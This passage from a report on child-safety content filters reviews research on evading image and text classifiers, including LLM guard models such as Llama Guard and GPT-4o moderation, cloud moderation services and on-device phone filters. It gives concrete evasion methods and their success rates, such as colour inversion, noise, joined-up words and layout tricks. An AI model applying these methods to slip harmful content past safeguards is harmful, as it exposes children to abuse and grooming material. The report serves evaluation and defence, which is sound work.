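The averages make the classifiers look far more robust than they are. A real attacker can choose the method that works best, so a classifier's robustness can be no higher than its lowest figure. NudeNet's 29.9% comes almost entirely from random noise, which isn't an attack, and an attacker using the long search would have evaded it every time. LAION's detector keeps half its accuracy on average, but the same search left it with one correct classification in a thousand.

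Qu and colleagues attacked both harmful and harmless images, trying to reverse the classification of each. Their figures are therefore not exact attack success rates for harmful images. But the mix of images hardly matters where the attacks reversed almost every classification.

The AI-generated images were also easier to alter in ways that fooled the classifiers. Under the quick attack, Stable Diffusion's filter kept 60.3% of its correct classifications on real images but only 35.3% on generated ones. The classifiers were generally less confident about generated images, so a smaller alteration was enough to change the classification.

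NudeNet is probably the closest of these models to a phone filter, because its developers trained a fairly small network from scratch. The other conventional classifiers build on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions from 400 million examples. Qu and colleagues conclude that starting from a large pre-trained network makes a classifier more robust. This is true against the quick attack but not against the long search, which left every conventional classifier with at most 0.3% of its correct verdicts. *Evasion attacks against on-device violent image classification deep learning models*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University, found that phone-sized violence classifiers without defences were also significantly vulnerable, but it is a small student project and adds only a little to the evidence.

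An attacker may have only part of the model. Croce and colleagues tested this case on LAION's nudity detector, a small classifier built on a publicly available version of CLIP. LAION had used the detector to help remove 176 million images from its dataset. The simulated attacker had CLIP but not the classifier, and could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The detector caught 99.6% of explicit images before the attack and 28.2% after it. When the attacker had the complete model, the detector caught none.

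Keeping the final part secret therefore helped only a little. Building a phone filter on a public network saves its maker a great deal of work, but an attacker may then already have most of the model without extracting anything from a phone. In a true substitute-model attack, the attacker has only a different model that does a similar job, and the attack usually succeeds less often.

Attackers who have no model to study can still learn from a classifier's verdicts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, recommend that testers report both the total number of tries and the number flagged, because a flagged try can lead an online service to suspend the attacker's account. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adds that unflagged tries also become a burden if an attack needs millions of them. On a phone that reports nothing to its maker, a flagged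 try normally loses the attacker only a little time. A limit on tries that is realistic for a website may therefore be too low for a phone.

### What robust training gains and costs

Croce and colleagues also built a detector that held up much better. It gives a picture the label of the most similar image in a labelled reference collection. They made one version with ordinary CLIP and another with an adversarially trained CLIP. They also tried combining the adversarially trained version with LAION's detector and blocking any picture that either flagged. In all the attacks in this comparison, the attacker was assumed to have partial knowledge of the detector.

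| Detector | Miss rate | Miss rate under attack | Wrongful-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 0.4% | 71.8% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary CLIP with reference images | 0.6% | 95.8% | 4.6% |
| Robust CLIP with reference images | 1.6% | 17.2% | 7.8% |
| LAION's detector and robust CLIP together | 0.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Robust training cut the miss rate under attack from 95.8% to 17.2%, and the miss rate on unaltered images rose by only one percentage point. This is some of the best evidence that makers can defend a nudity filter against small, calculated changes to images.

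The robust detector also blocked more harmless images than LAION's did. A child who scrolls past 2,000 harmless images in a day would have about 36 blocked at LAION's rate, 156 at the robust detector's rate and 208 with the two together. Few families would put up with that. Croce and colleagues were mainly interested in cleaning up datasets, where discarding some harmless pictures does little damage. They also used a small reference collection, because storing many explicit images on their servers was problematic, and they expect a larger one to improve the results. A phone maker could also reduce wrongful blocks by raising the threshold, but then more harmful images would get through.

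The researchers attacked the two detectors separately and counted a picture as missed if both attacks worked, even when they needed different alterations. A real attacker would need a single altered version that fools both, so the combined detector's 9.0% miss rate may be too high. However, the researchers also assumed that the attacker lacked the final part of LAION's detector. An attacker who had it could defeat that detector completely, and by the same method of counting, the combined miss rate would rise to the robust detector's 17.2%.

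Qu and colleagues report an even more striking improvement after giving LLaVA further training on their labelled images. The new version kept at least 92.6% of its correct verdicts under each of the three attacks, compared with as little as 45.8% for the original. The training images had not been attacked, so it isn't obvious why robustness should have risen so much. The model may be more robust, or these particular attacks may have worked less well on it, which researchers have often mistaken for robustness.

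### How tests mislead

Adversarial testing has a poor record. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be wrong, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), their checklist called for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and checks that each search had converged. The main faults in testing that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists are still much the same.

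One fault is stopping the search too early. Carlini argues in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that no sensible threat model includes an attacker who can run a short search but not one ten times as long. The UnsafeBench results may contain an example of this fault. The long search was the most effective attack against all five conventional classifiers, but against LLaVA it left 71.2% of verdicts correct, while the boundary search left only 45.8%. This suggests that the long search did not find the worst changes for LLaVA, perhaps because LLaVA replies in words, which a separate network turns into a verdict. LLaVA's true robustness is at most 45.8%, and a better search might lower that bound.

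Two teams can also get different results from nominally the same attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame unverified attack software, unequal computing budgets and comparisons between mismatched models. They built AttackBench, which ranks versions of gradient attacks under equal conditions so that testers can choose a strong one. Naming the attack therefore doesn't show that a test was demanding.

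A defence can hide the gradient without removing the weakness. If a filter rounds its score to the nearest tenth, for example, a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't affect the score. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack can't use it to work out how to change the picture. But the picture may still be just as close to one that the filter would pass, and an attack that works without gradients, or uses the gradient of a similar model, could find that picture.

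Such illusions are common. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, includes one that uses no gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robustness than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Auto-ART* also describes two later cases. One well-established form of adversarial training can hide gradients under certain settings. A defence that uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification looked stronger than it was because testers had made only one attempt per image and calculated the gradients wrongly.

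Croce and colleagues ran three checks for overstated robustness on their similarity networks. Robustness fell to zero when they allowed large enough changes, as it should, because a large enough change can turn any picture into a different one. Longer searches found few additional failures. An attack that used no gradients did no better than the white-box attacks, which should normally be stronger because they have more information. A test that fails any of these checks probably overstates robustness.

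AutoAttack is a strong standard attack whose fixed settings make results easy to compare, but it attacks every model in the same way, so it can miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined 13 published defences. The researchers read each defence's paper for clues about what might still be vulnerable, designed an attack for that defence and revised it as they learned from each attempt. Most of the defences added no robustness, though the researchers thought some of the ideas behind them might still help in other versions.

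The remaining fault is using software to check that people can still recognise the content. Testers are tempted to do this because human checks take time and expose people to disturbing images. The simplest software substitutes measure how far the pixels have changed, which can have little to do with what people see. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, whether invisible noise added to a photo can stop AI tools from undressing the person in it. They found that a standard measure of pixel similarity was essentially uncorrelated with how well the photo was protected.

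Nudity detectors can also be unreliable for judging whether an attack succeeded. *VisualErase* (2026) presents a method for removing an image generator's ability to draw nudity, and tests it with attacks that try to restore that ability. Measured with the nudity detector NudeNet, two of the attacks had success rates of 19.5% and 30.5%. A separate evaluation found no recognisable explicit anatomy in either set of images. Detectors can react to skin colour or to censored pictures, so a test that relies on one may count harmless images as successful attacks.

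More advanced similarity networks match human judgement well on ordinary pictures, but attackers can fool them too. In tests by Croce and colleagues, one leading network agreed with people about which of two pictures was more like a third in 96.2% of cases. Small changes designed to mislead the network cut agreement to 0.5%. If an attack on the filter also happens to affect the similarity network, the network's output can't be used to tell whether the content has survived.

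People therefore need to check the results, but they can check a sample. Suppose a filter catches 1,000 harmful images, and an attack then gets 200 of them past it. If reviewers examine a random 100 of the 200 and can no longer recognise harmful content in 30, the attack's real success rate is about 14% rather than 20%. Reviewers also need protection. Qu and colleagues did all the labelling themselves to avoid exposing anyone else, and they limited their hours, scheduled breaks and held regular mental health check-ins.

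## Laboratory tests of text classifiers

Text filters check messages and comments for threats, insults, sexual approaches and similar material. Evading them can take even less skill than evading an image filter, because misspelling a word may be enough. Testing them is harder than testing image filters, because testers must decide whether an altered message still means the same thing.

### Why text is different

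Edits to text are harder to hide than edits to an image, where nobody notices if a pixel gets darker by one level out of 255. The smallest edit to text changes a whole character, and readers can see almost every edit. An attacker can use a gradient to find which words contribute most to the score, but then has to try whole replacements for them. If each word in a ten-word message has five acceptable alternatives, the message has 6^10, or about 60 million, possible versions, counting the original.

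Changing one letter can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "We are not moving house" becomes "We are now moving house." The number of changed letters is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit preserves the meaning.

The way a classifier splits up text affects which edits evade it. Many older classifiers use whole words and treat every word outside their vocabulary as the same "unknown" item, so they cannot tell a misspelt insult from a misspelt compliment. Character-based classifiers use short runs of letters, many of which stay the same when a word is misspelt. Current language models mostly use pieces of words.

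| Family | What changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level | Letters, spacing or punctuation | "homework" becomes "homewrok" |
| Word-level | Single words, usually to synonyms | "The film was awful" becomes "The film was dreadful" |
| Sentence-level | The whole wording | "Be quiet" becomes "I'd love some silence in here" |
| Coded slang | What a word means within a group | Friends say "library" when they mean the skate park |
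| Language switching | The language of part of the message | "See you tomorrow" becomes "See you mañana" |
| Text in an image | The medium | Icing on a cake spells "Happy birthday" |

Character-level changes include replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which lookalike and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Spelling correction can undo many character-level changes, but it is much less useful against common synonyms and rewritten sentences, which contain no errors to correct.

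Coded slang depends on knowledge that readers share and the filter lacks. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how activists on the Chinese social network Weibo replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same but have other meanings. Testers can't generate such terms mechanically and have to collect them from the people who use them. If a phrase such as "going to the library" becomes code, adding it to a filter may also block messages from children who really are going there.

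Switching languages within a message can defeat a filter that works well in each language separately, because the message may contain too little of either language to trigger it. Text in an image gets past any filter that checks only typed text.

### Checking that the meaning survives

The most direct check is to ask people what they can read. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) did this for an attack that hides a short harmful phrase in harmless text, such as a hotel review, and uses layout and emphasis to make the phrase stand out to readers. In two rounds, 370 adults judged the results. The first round narrowed 108 layouts to 21. In the second, 250 people read altered texts on their phones, reported whether they could see all, some or none of the harmful content, and typed what they had found.

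The typed answers showed that the multiple-choice answers were unreliable. Some people who said they recognised everything had found only one or two offensive words, while others who said they had seen "some" typed the whole sentence. A few only copied words from the survey question. The researchers corrected the results by hand and kept ten layouts that at least 80% of people could read.

People may also find harm because a survey tells them to look for it. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving other participants the same warnings but showing them only harmless texts. These participants wrongly reported harm in about 3% of judgements, so guessing can't explain recognition rates above 80%. But someone reading messages casually might miss phrases that a forewarned participant would find. For tests of a children's filter, the participants need to resemble the children who would receive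 the messages. A teenager may understand slang that puzzles an adult, and a seven-year-old may be unable to read a scrambled word that an adult reads easily.

Software checks take less work than manual review. One kind measures how many words two texts share. By that measure, "The party is at six" and "The party is not at six" are nearly identical, while "Dinner's ready" and "Come and eat" have nothing in common. Another kind uses a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. This can match paraphrases that share no words, but it can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only by a "not". Yang and colleagues used both kinds and still needed the manual review.

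Altering a message can remove its harm without changing its topic. In one example that Chai and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, "knuckleheads" replaces a misogynistic insult, and the classifier's verdict changes from hateful to not hateful. The new verdict is arguably correct. In another, a plain death threat becomes an offer to send someone "to heaven today", which is still a threat. Judges therefore need to say both what the message means and whether it is still harmful.

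### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely its rudeness is to make people leave a discussion. It runs on servers, not phones, but researchers have tested it for almost a decade, so its record shows how evasion results change over time.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested small spelling and punctuation changes to the offensive words in nine rude phrases from the service's demonstration website. The changes lowered the phrases' toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. Negating the phrases instead, as in "not an idiot", left the scores at 65–84%. The scores evidently depended more on particular words than on the meaning of the sentence. Nine chosen phrases are not enough to establish a failure rate, but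 a misspelling that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could compile a list for other people to use.

A year later, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested the same edits on an updated version of Perspective, and the scores ranged from 38% to 94%. One phrase that had scored 20% after editing in 2017 now scored 94%. The researchers then removed the spaces from each phrase and added the word "love". All nine scores dropped to 37% or less, within the range that Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic.

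They also tested seven research classifiers with six simpler attacks. Running words together reduced the F1 score for hateful text to 0.01 or less for all five word-based classifiers. The scores of the two character-based classifiers fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55. Adversarial training reversed much of the drop caused by misspellings but hardly helped the word-based classifiers with joined-up text, because each joined-up sentence was a new, unknown word.

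In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) found that Perspective still had serious weaknesses after another update. In the 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, Perspective caught 78% of unaltered hateful texts but only 1.5% after a change of layout. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which outsiders will no longer be able to repeat these tests. A phone filter can change just as much with an update, so a disclosure has to name the version tested.

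### A defence that rewrites the message

Chai and colleagues set out to build a detector that would hold up against several families of attack, including ones it had not met in training. They used three collections of short posts:

- **ETHOS:** 998 social media comments, 44% of them hate speech.
- **PHEME:** 6,425 tweets about news events, 37% of which journalists had labelled as rumours.
- **White Supremacist:** 10,319 posts from the forum Stormfront, 12% of them hateful.

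They set aside 100, 643 and 1,032 posts respectively for testing. The paper's main text gives detailed results only for the rumours.

The researchers assumed that attackers know how the detector works and that defenders don't know which attack is coming. They used four existing attacks: DeepWordBug alters characters; TFAdjusted swaps influential words for synonyms; TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text; and ExplainDrive finds the features that matter most to the verdict and alters them at several levels. They ran these attacks against BERT, a widely used language network that developers can train as a classifier, and four related networks.

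Their defence assumes that an attacker has to preserve a post's meaning but usually needs particular wording to fool the classifier. A language model rewrites each post several times, and the classifier scores the original and all the rewrites. The average score determines whether the post is classed as harmful. The researchers used an open version of LLaMA to rewrite the posts because many advanced models refuse to process harmful text.

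They also give a lower limit on the chance of a correct verdict:

1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

N is the number of rewrites, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ² is 0.04 and δ is 0.2, the lower limit is zero with no rewrites and 90% with nine. The formula works because averaging cancels out independent errors. It assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and that the errors are independent. If every rewrite keeps the attacker's euphemism, the detector may misjudge them all.

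The table gives attack success rates on the rumour collection, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Attack | BERT alone | BERT with rewriting | Five detectors with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 56.9% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| TFAdjusted (words) | 58.3% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| TREPAT (sentences) | 43.6% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| ExplainDrive (several levels) | 75.0% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Rewriting helped against every attack, but its margin over other defences was smaller. In each method's worst case, attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time against the best rival using BERT, compared with 31.9% against rewriting. For the best rival using several detectors, the rate was 24.4%, compared with 19.7% for rewriting.

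The complete system adds weighting and adversarial training. It gives more weight to detectors whose scores vary little between rewrites and to rewrites on which the detectors agree. The training alternates between improving the detectors and improving the weights. The three kinds of attack used in training succeeded 10.6% of the time, and the system classified 85.6% of all test posts correctly after the attacks. ExplainDrive, an attack the researchers kept out of training, succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with about 15% against the strongest rival systems. With BERT as the only detector, ExplainDrive succeeded 30.7% of the time, so using several detectors helped most against the unfamiliar attack.

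This is good evidence that a defence can work against more than one family of attack, but the percentages don't apply to a filter on a child's phone. Spotting a rumour is a different task from spotting a threat. The rates also appear to include both harmful posts that got through and harmless posts that an attack caused the system to flag. The main text describes no check by human readers that the altered posts kept their meaning, so some of the successes may not be real evasions. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because with nine rewrites and five detectors, a phone would have to run a language model and then make 50 classifications for every message.

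### Classifiers built on language models

Many newer filters are large language models trained to judge messages. Yang and colleagues tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and "guard models" such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows results for hateful text when the attacker had one attempt and used a layout that 92% of people could read.

| System | Miss rate | Miss rate under attack |
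|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 8.8% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion weights | 45.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 95.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 13.2% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 88.2% |

With three attempts, detection fell below 1%. Older character- and word-level attacks got past GPT-4o only 8% to 10% of the time. Language models have therefore become better at handling misspellings and synonyms but remain weak against an attack that depends on how the text looks.

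Much of the effect comes from surrounding the phrase with harmless words. On one set of texts, this alone got about 70% past Perspective, and adding visual emphasis raised the figure to 99%. Some layouts need highlighting or coloured text, which many messaging apps don't offer, but the attack still worked well without highlighting.

One possible remedy is to check a picture of the message as it appears on the screen. The filter would then have to read text in images reliably, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Making MLLMs Blind* that leading models often couldn't. They assembled 1,700 images in which harmful text was tiny, faint, distorted, blended into scenery or disguised by its context. Three people checked each image, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on what the text said.

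GPT-5 passed 98.6% of the images as safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5%. These figures are miss rates under attack, although Li and colleagues call them attack success rates, because the divisor was all the images. Newer versions of both models have since come out and may do better.

The models failed to read some of the hidden text and failed to interpret some of the text they could read. GPT-5 transcribed the text in only 10% of the images that made it hard to see. Gemini transcribed 64% of the text that was legible but disguised by its context, yet it still passed 84% of those images. The transcription rates may be too high, because the researchers counted any reply that contained all the characters of the hidden text as a success, and a long reply can contain them by chance.

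Further training on half of the images reduced one smaller model's miss rate under attack from 95.0% to 13.5% on the other half, but raised its wrongful-block rate from 1.6% to 8.2%. The share of hidden text the model could transcribe rose only from 25% to 35%, so Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what such images look like. It might therefore do much worse on a new kind of disguise.

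### Models small enough for a phone

To fit models onto phones, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, or store each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. A model with 2 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits.

The tests by Chai and colleagues allow one direct comparison between BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from it. When each served as the only detector in the full defence, attacks of the kinds used in training succeeded 18.1% of the time against DistilBERT and 14.9% against BERT. For the unfamiliar attack, the rates were 31.8% and 30.7%. Using the smaller model reduced robustness somewhat, but much less than using one detector instead of five.

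Yang and colleagues report a bigger gap for ShieldGemma. Older text attacks got past the version with 2 billion weights about 62% of the time and the version with 9 billion about 38% of the time. Against each version, three different attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, which suggests that many of the texts might have passed unaltered. If so, the gap is partly due to the smaller version missing more harmful text even without an attack. Li and colleagues found that size made little difference in detecting text hidden in images. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights missed 91.9% of such text, and one with 235 billion missed 90.4%.

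Quantisation could make a classifier more or less robust. Chai and colleagues describe a defence for image classifiers that pairs a full-precision network with one using 2 or 4 bits per weight, because the coarser network is more robust to altered pictures. But rounding can merely hide the gradient that some attacks use, and many text attacks work by trial and error without it. The image result is therefore weak evidence about the robustness of a quantised text filter.

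A maker can find out how compression affects its own filter by testing the exact model it ships. Suppose the full-size model misses 80 of 1,000 harmful messages and the compressed one misses 85. The totals hardly differ, but the compressed model might miss 30 messages that the full-size one caught and catch 25 that the full-size one missed. Testers should therefore compare the two models message by message. They also need to use each attack to create new messages against the compressed model, because messages altered to fool the full-size model may not be the ones that best fool the compressed one.

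### Meaning spread over a conversation

The posts in the three collections that Chai and colleagues used average about 20 words, and the harmful phrases in the study by Yang and colleagues have fewer than ten. Grooming and bullying often can't be recognised from so little text.

An adult who is grooming a child may ask how school was, say that the child seems mature for their age, ask whether their parents check their phone, and suggest moving to another app. Each message could be innocent, and the danger lies in the sequence and in who is writing. Twenty classmates might bully a child by each posting "nice shoes" under the same photo, which the child knows is mockery. Conversely, close friends may exchange insults that would be alarming from a stranger.

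A filter can score each message together with the ones before it. More context takes more memory and computing time, and the phone has to keep a record of a child's private conversations. A groomer may work over weeks, but if two people exchange 100 messages a day, a filter that keeps the last 50 covers only about half a day.

Adding harmless text can also help an attacker. When Gröndahl and colleagues added unrelated harmless words to hateful text, the F1 scores of the character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Small talk could have the same effect in a conversation. An attacker could also split a sentence across several messages, as someone might innocently send "see you", "at the" and "park". A filter that scores each message separately would never process the full sentence.

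Tests therefore need whole conversations, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a parent asking who is at home. They also need to measure how early the filter warns. Suppose a filter warns in 90 of 100 staged grooming conversations, but in 40 of those the warning comes only after the adult has asked for a photo. Its miss rate is 10% by a simple count, but it warned in time in only half the conversations.

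False warnings add up over a conversation, so parents would find the number per week of normal use easier to interpret than the rate per message.

### Details that only text needs

A text filter needs separate test results for each language it supports, whereas an image filter can often be tested on the same pictures in several countries. The disclosure should list the supported languages, give the miss rate and miss rate under attack for each, and state whether the testers tried messages that mix languages. Li and colleagues, for example, caution that their work covers mainly Chinese and English.

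Results also need to cover dialects and informal speech, with wrongful-block rates for each. In 2018, adding a common swear word to "You are great" raised its Perspective score from 3% to 82%, though it was still a compliment. A filter with that fault would repeatedly interrupt teenagers who swear among friends. Scores also depend on where the test messages came from. The two-category classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on text like their training data, but only 0.11 to 0.51 on other collections.

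For slang, the disclosure should give the date testers collected the terms and the age group and country the terms came from. A filter tested on terms from March 2025 may miss many that children use in December 2026, even if its software hasn't changed. The maker can publish the date and the failure rate without printing the terms.

Finally, a text disclosure needs to state how much of a conversation the filter considers, in both messages and time. "Up to 50 messages, for no more than 24 hours" is far more informative to a parent than "understands conversations". The disclosure should also state whether the filter checks both sides of a conversation and whether it can connect messages from different apps. If it can't connect them, and a groomer persuades a child to switch apps, the filter may not take the earlier messages into account.

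## Tests of services and phones already in use

The laboratory tests mostly used research models that anyone can download. Companies might protect their commercial products better, and tests of products in use can show whether they do. The most detailed results come from tests of cloud services, which check pictures that apps and websites send them. Researchers know much less about how often people can evade the filters on children's phones.

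### Seven simple changes, three cloud services

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) reports a black-box test of Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation, which websites and apps use to screen the pictures their users upload. The researchers made about 600,000 queries, altering the pictures in ways that require ordinary software and no knowledge of the model.

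Three of the seven changes have a fixed strength. One turns the picture grey, one swaps the colour channels (so red areas might come out blue), and one inverts the colours to make a photographic negative. The other four, which can be weak or strong, are two kinds of blur, random noise across the whole picture, and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

To compare the services, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 pornographic images from LSPD, a collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and ordinary pictures. They calculated that about 665 would have been enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. The percentages in the table are attack success rates.

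| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged before any change | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Inverting the colours got 423 of the 962 flagged images past Amazon's service, but only 62 past Google's and 74 past OpenAI's. The gap between Google and OpenAI could be chance, but the gap between Amazon and the other two is too large for that.

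Removing all colour had almost no effect, so Amazon's weakness probably isn't a simple reliance on skin colour. Inversion also swaps light and dark, turning highlights into shadows, and the model's training data may have included few such pictures. Amazon doesn't publish enough about its model for outsiders to check.

A service could counter this trick by checking the negative of every picture as well as the original. That would double the work and might wrongly block more pictures. Noise is harder to counter because it destroys part of the picture and is different every time.

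### How the design of the test affects the figures

Alecci and colleagues didn't use the labels that came with the images to decide which ones to attack. They ran each service on the unaltered images and attacked only those it had flagged. They had a good reason, since people and companies disagree about which images are unsafe, and those disputes shouldn't affect an attack success rate. But this approach leaves out every image that a service missed at the start. If all 1,000 images count as harmful, the published counts also give miss rates:

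| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 3.8% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Miss rate under attack, colours inverted | 46.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| Miss rate under attack, salt-and-pepper noise | 47.6% | 32.7% | 36.5% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that a service would still miss the altered versions of images it missed unaltered. For colour inversion, the attack success rates of OpenAI and Google differ by less than two percentage points, but OpenAI's miss rate under attack is about twice Google's because OpenAI missed more of the unaltered images.

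The set of images also differed slightly between services. The 985 images that Google flagged probably include borderline ones that OpenAI did not flag, and borderline images tend to be the easiest to push below a threshold. A service that flags them can therefore seem less robust than one that doesn't. It would be fairer to compare success rates on the images that all three services flagged.

What counted as a flag also differed between services. OpenAI's service returns its own yes-or-no verdict. Amazon's returns labels such as "Explicit Nudity", and the researchers treated any label as a flag. Google's rates the likelihood of each of five categories, from very unlikely to very likely, and the researchers counted only the top two levels. A website that blocked pictures at a lower level would let fewer altered ones through.

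Amazon's rule looks the hardest for an attacker to meet, because an altered picture has to lose every label. A website that acted only on certain labels might therefore miss even more inverted pictures than Amazon's result suggests.

The paper doesn't report how often each service wrongly blocks harmless pictures, so its figures can't show which service is best. A service that flagged every picture would have an attack success rate of zero.

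### Whether the altered pictures are still recognisable

Enough noise or blur will hide anything, so the researchers limited the strength of the four adjustable changes. They used a similarity score called MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. For each picture and type of change, they kept the strongest tested version that still scored above a set floor. The noise figures in the table use a floor of 0.6.

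The researchers say that greyscale and inverted pictures remain recognisable, and few people would dispute this. For noise, however, the similarity score is a poor substitute for human judgement, and the paper describes no test with viewers. At the same score, speckles could hide a small detail in a crowded scene but leave a body that fills the frame obvious. Some of the successes at 0.6 may therefore not be real evasions.

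Similarity scores can also be too low. An inverted picture would probably score badly because light and dark have changed places, although a viewer could tell at once what it showed. A tester who set a strict minimum score for every change could therefore exclude the attack that worked best on Amazon. The researchers avoided this by setting no minimum for the fixed changes.

In other ways the figures may understate the danger. The researchers kept the strongest permitted version of each picture, whereas an attacker would keep any version that got through. They also report each change separately. On Amazon's service, an attacker who tried both inversion and salt-and-pepper noise would succeed with between 438 and 861 of the 962 flagged images, depending on how many images both changes worked on.

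A further test used the same pornographic images and only OpenAI's service. The researchers looked for the weakest version of each alteration that changed the verdict, this time without requiring a minimum similarity to the original. Random noise changed the verdict at some strength on every flagged image, salt-and-pepper noise on 99.56%, and the two kinds of blur on 89.14% and 85.96%. Some of the altered images may have been unrecognisable. Where noise succeeded, it typically needed about 40% of the maximum strength tested, but this figure is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the maximum themselves.

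### Differences by type of harm

Alecci and colleagues tested other kinds of harmful content only on OpenAI's service, which is free to use. They took 3,010 images from three UnsafeBench categories (sexual content, violence and self-harm) because the service doesn't check pictures for most of the other categories. They also used Hateful Memes, a collection of memes whose harm can depend on the picture and caption together.

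| | LSPD | UnsafeBench, three categories | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged before any change | 912 of 1,000 | 704 of 3,010 | 1,337 of 11,605 |
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour channels swapped | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Colours inverted | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

Inverting the colours worked more than four times as often on the UnsafeBench images as on the pornography. This may be because pornography is unambiguous, so its scores start far above the threshold, while UnsafeBench includes paintings, AI-generated scenes and other images that a classifier may only just flag. The paper doesn't report the scores needed to check this.

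Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service, followed by sexual images, while violent images were the hardest at most of the similarity floors. This comparison averages results across all the changes, so it doesn't show which category is weakest against an attacker who picks the best change for each picture. It is still a reason to publish a separate rate for each category, because a filter that covers both nudity and gore could have a good overall rate but do badly on one of them.

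The results for memes are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks only text for hate, and the researchers submitted each meme as a picture. The service therefore presumably flagged the 1,337 memes for violence, sex or self-harm. The experiment shows that simple changes can reverse those decisions, but it provides little evidence about hate detection.

### What is different about a phone

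These figures don't apply to phone filters, because all three services run on companies' own computers and use different models. A phone filter might do better, since it often has a narrower task, or worse, since it has less computing power. Finding out requires running similar tests on the phone itself, which is in some respects easier for both testers and attackers.

Cloud operators can limit queries or charge for them. These controls aren't always strict. Alecci and colleagues were able to send 600,000 queries, though cost was one reason they ran only the smaller comparison on Amazon and Google.

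A phone filter works without an internet connection, so the phone's owner can test it for as long as they like without the maker knowing. If a phone could check 20 pictures a second, 600,000 checks would take a little over eight hours.

An attacker who has the phone may also be able to study the model itself. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine of the company Skyld AI report that they could make Google's phone filter pass harmful pictures and flag harmless ones. They give no success rates, and the only examples they show are harmless pictures that the filter blurred.

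Guyomard and colleagues report that all Android devices share the same SafetyCore model. A weakness that one skilled person finds on one phone may therefore exist on a very large number of others. A maker could install slightly different models on different phones, but it would then have to test every variant, and attacks on one model often work on similar ones. A single successful attack tool could do more harm when more phones are at risk, even if the attack success rate stays the same.

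Fixing a weakness also takes longer on phones. A cloud operator can replace its model once and give every user the new version immediately, but a phone maker has to send an update to each device and wait for it to install. If a filter runs on 10 million phones and 80% of them install a fix within a month, two million are still exposed at the end of that month, and some of these may be too old to receive updates. Attackers can start testing the new version on the day it comes out.

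An update can help the maker because a picture altered to fool the old model may not fool the new one, and the attacker may have to start again. This helps only if the new model is harder to attack, or if updates arrive faster than attackers can adapt.

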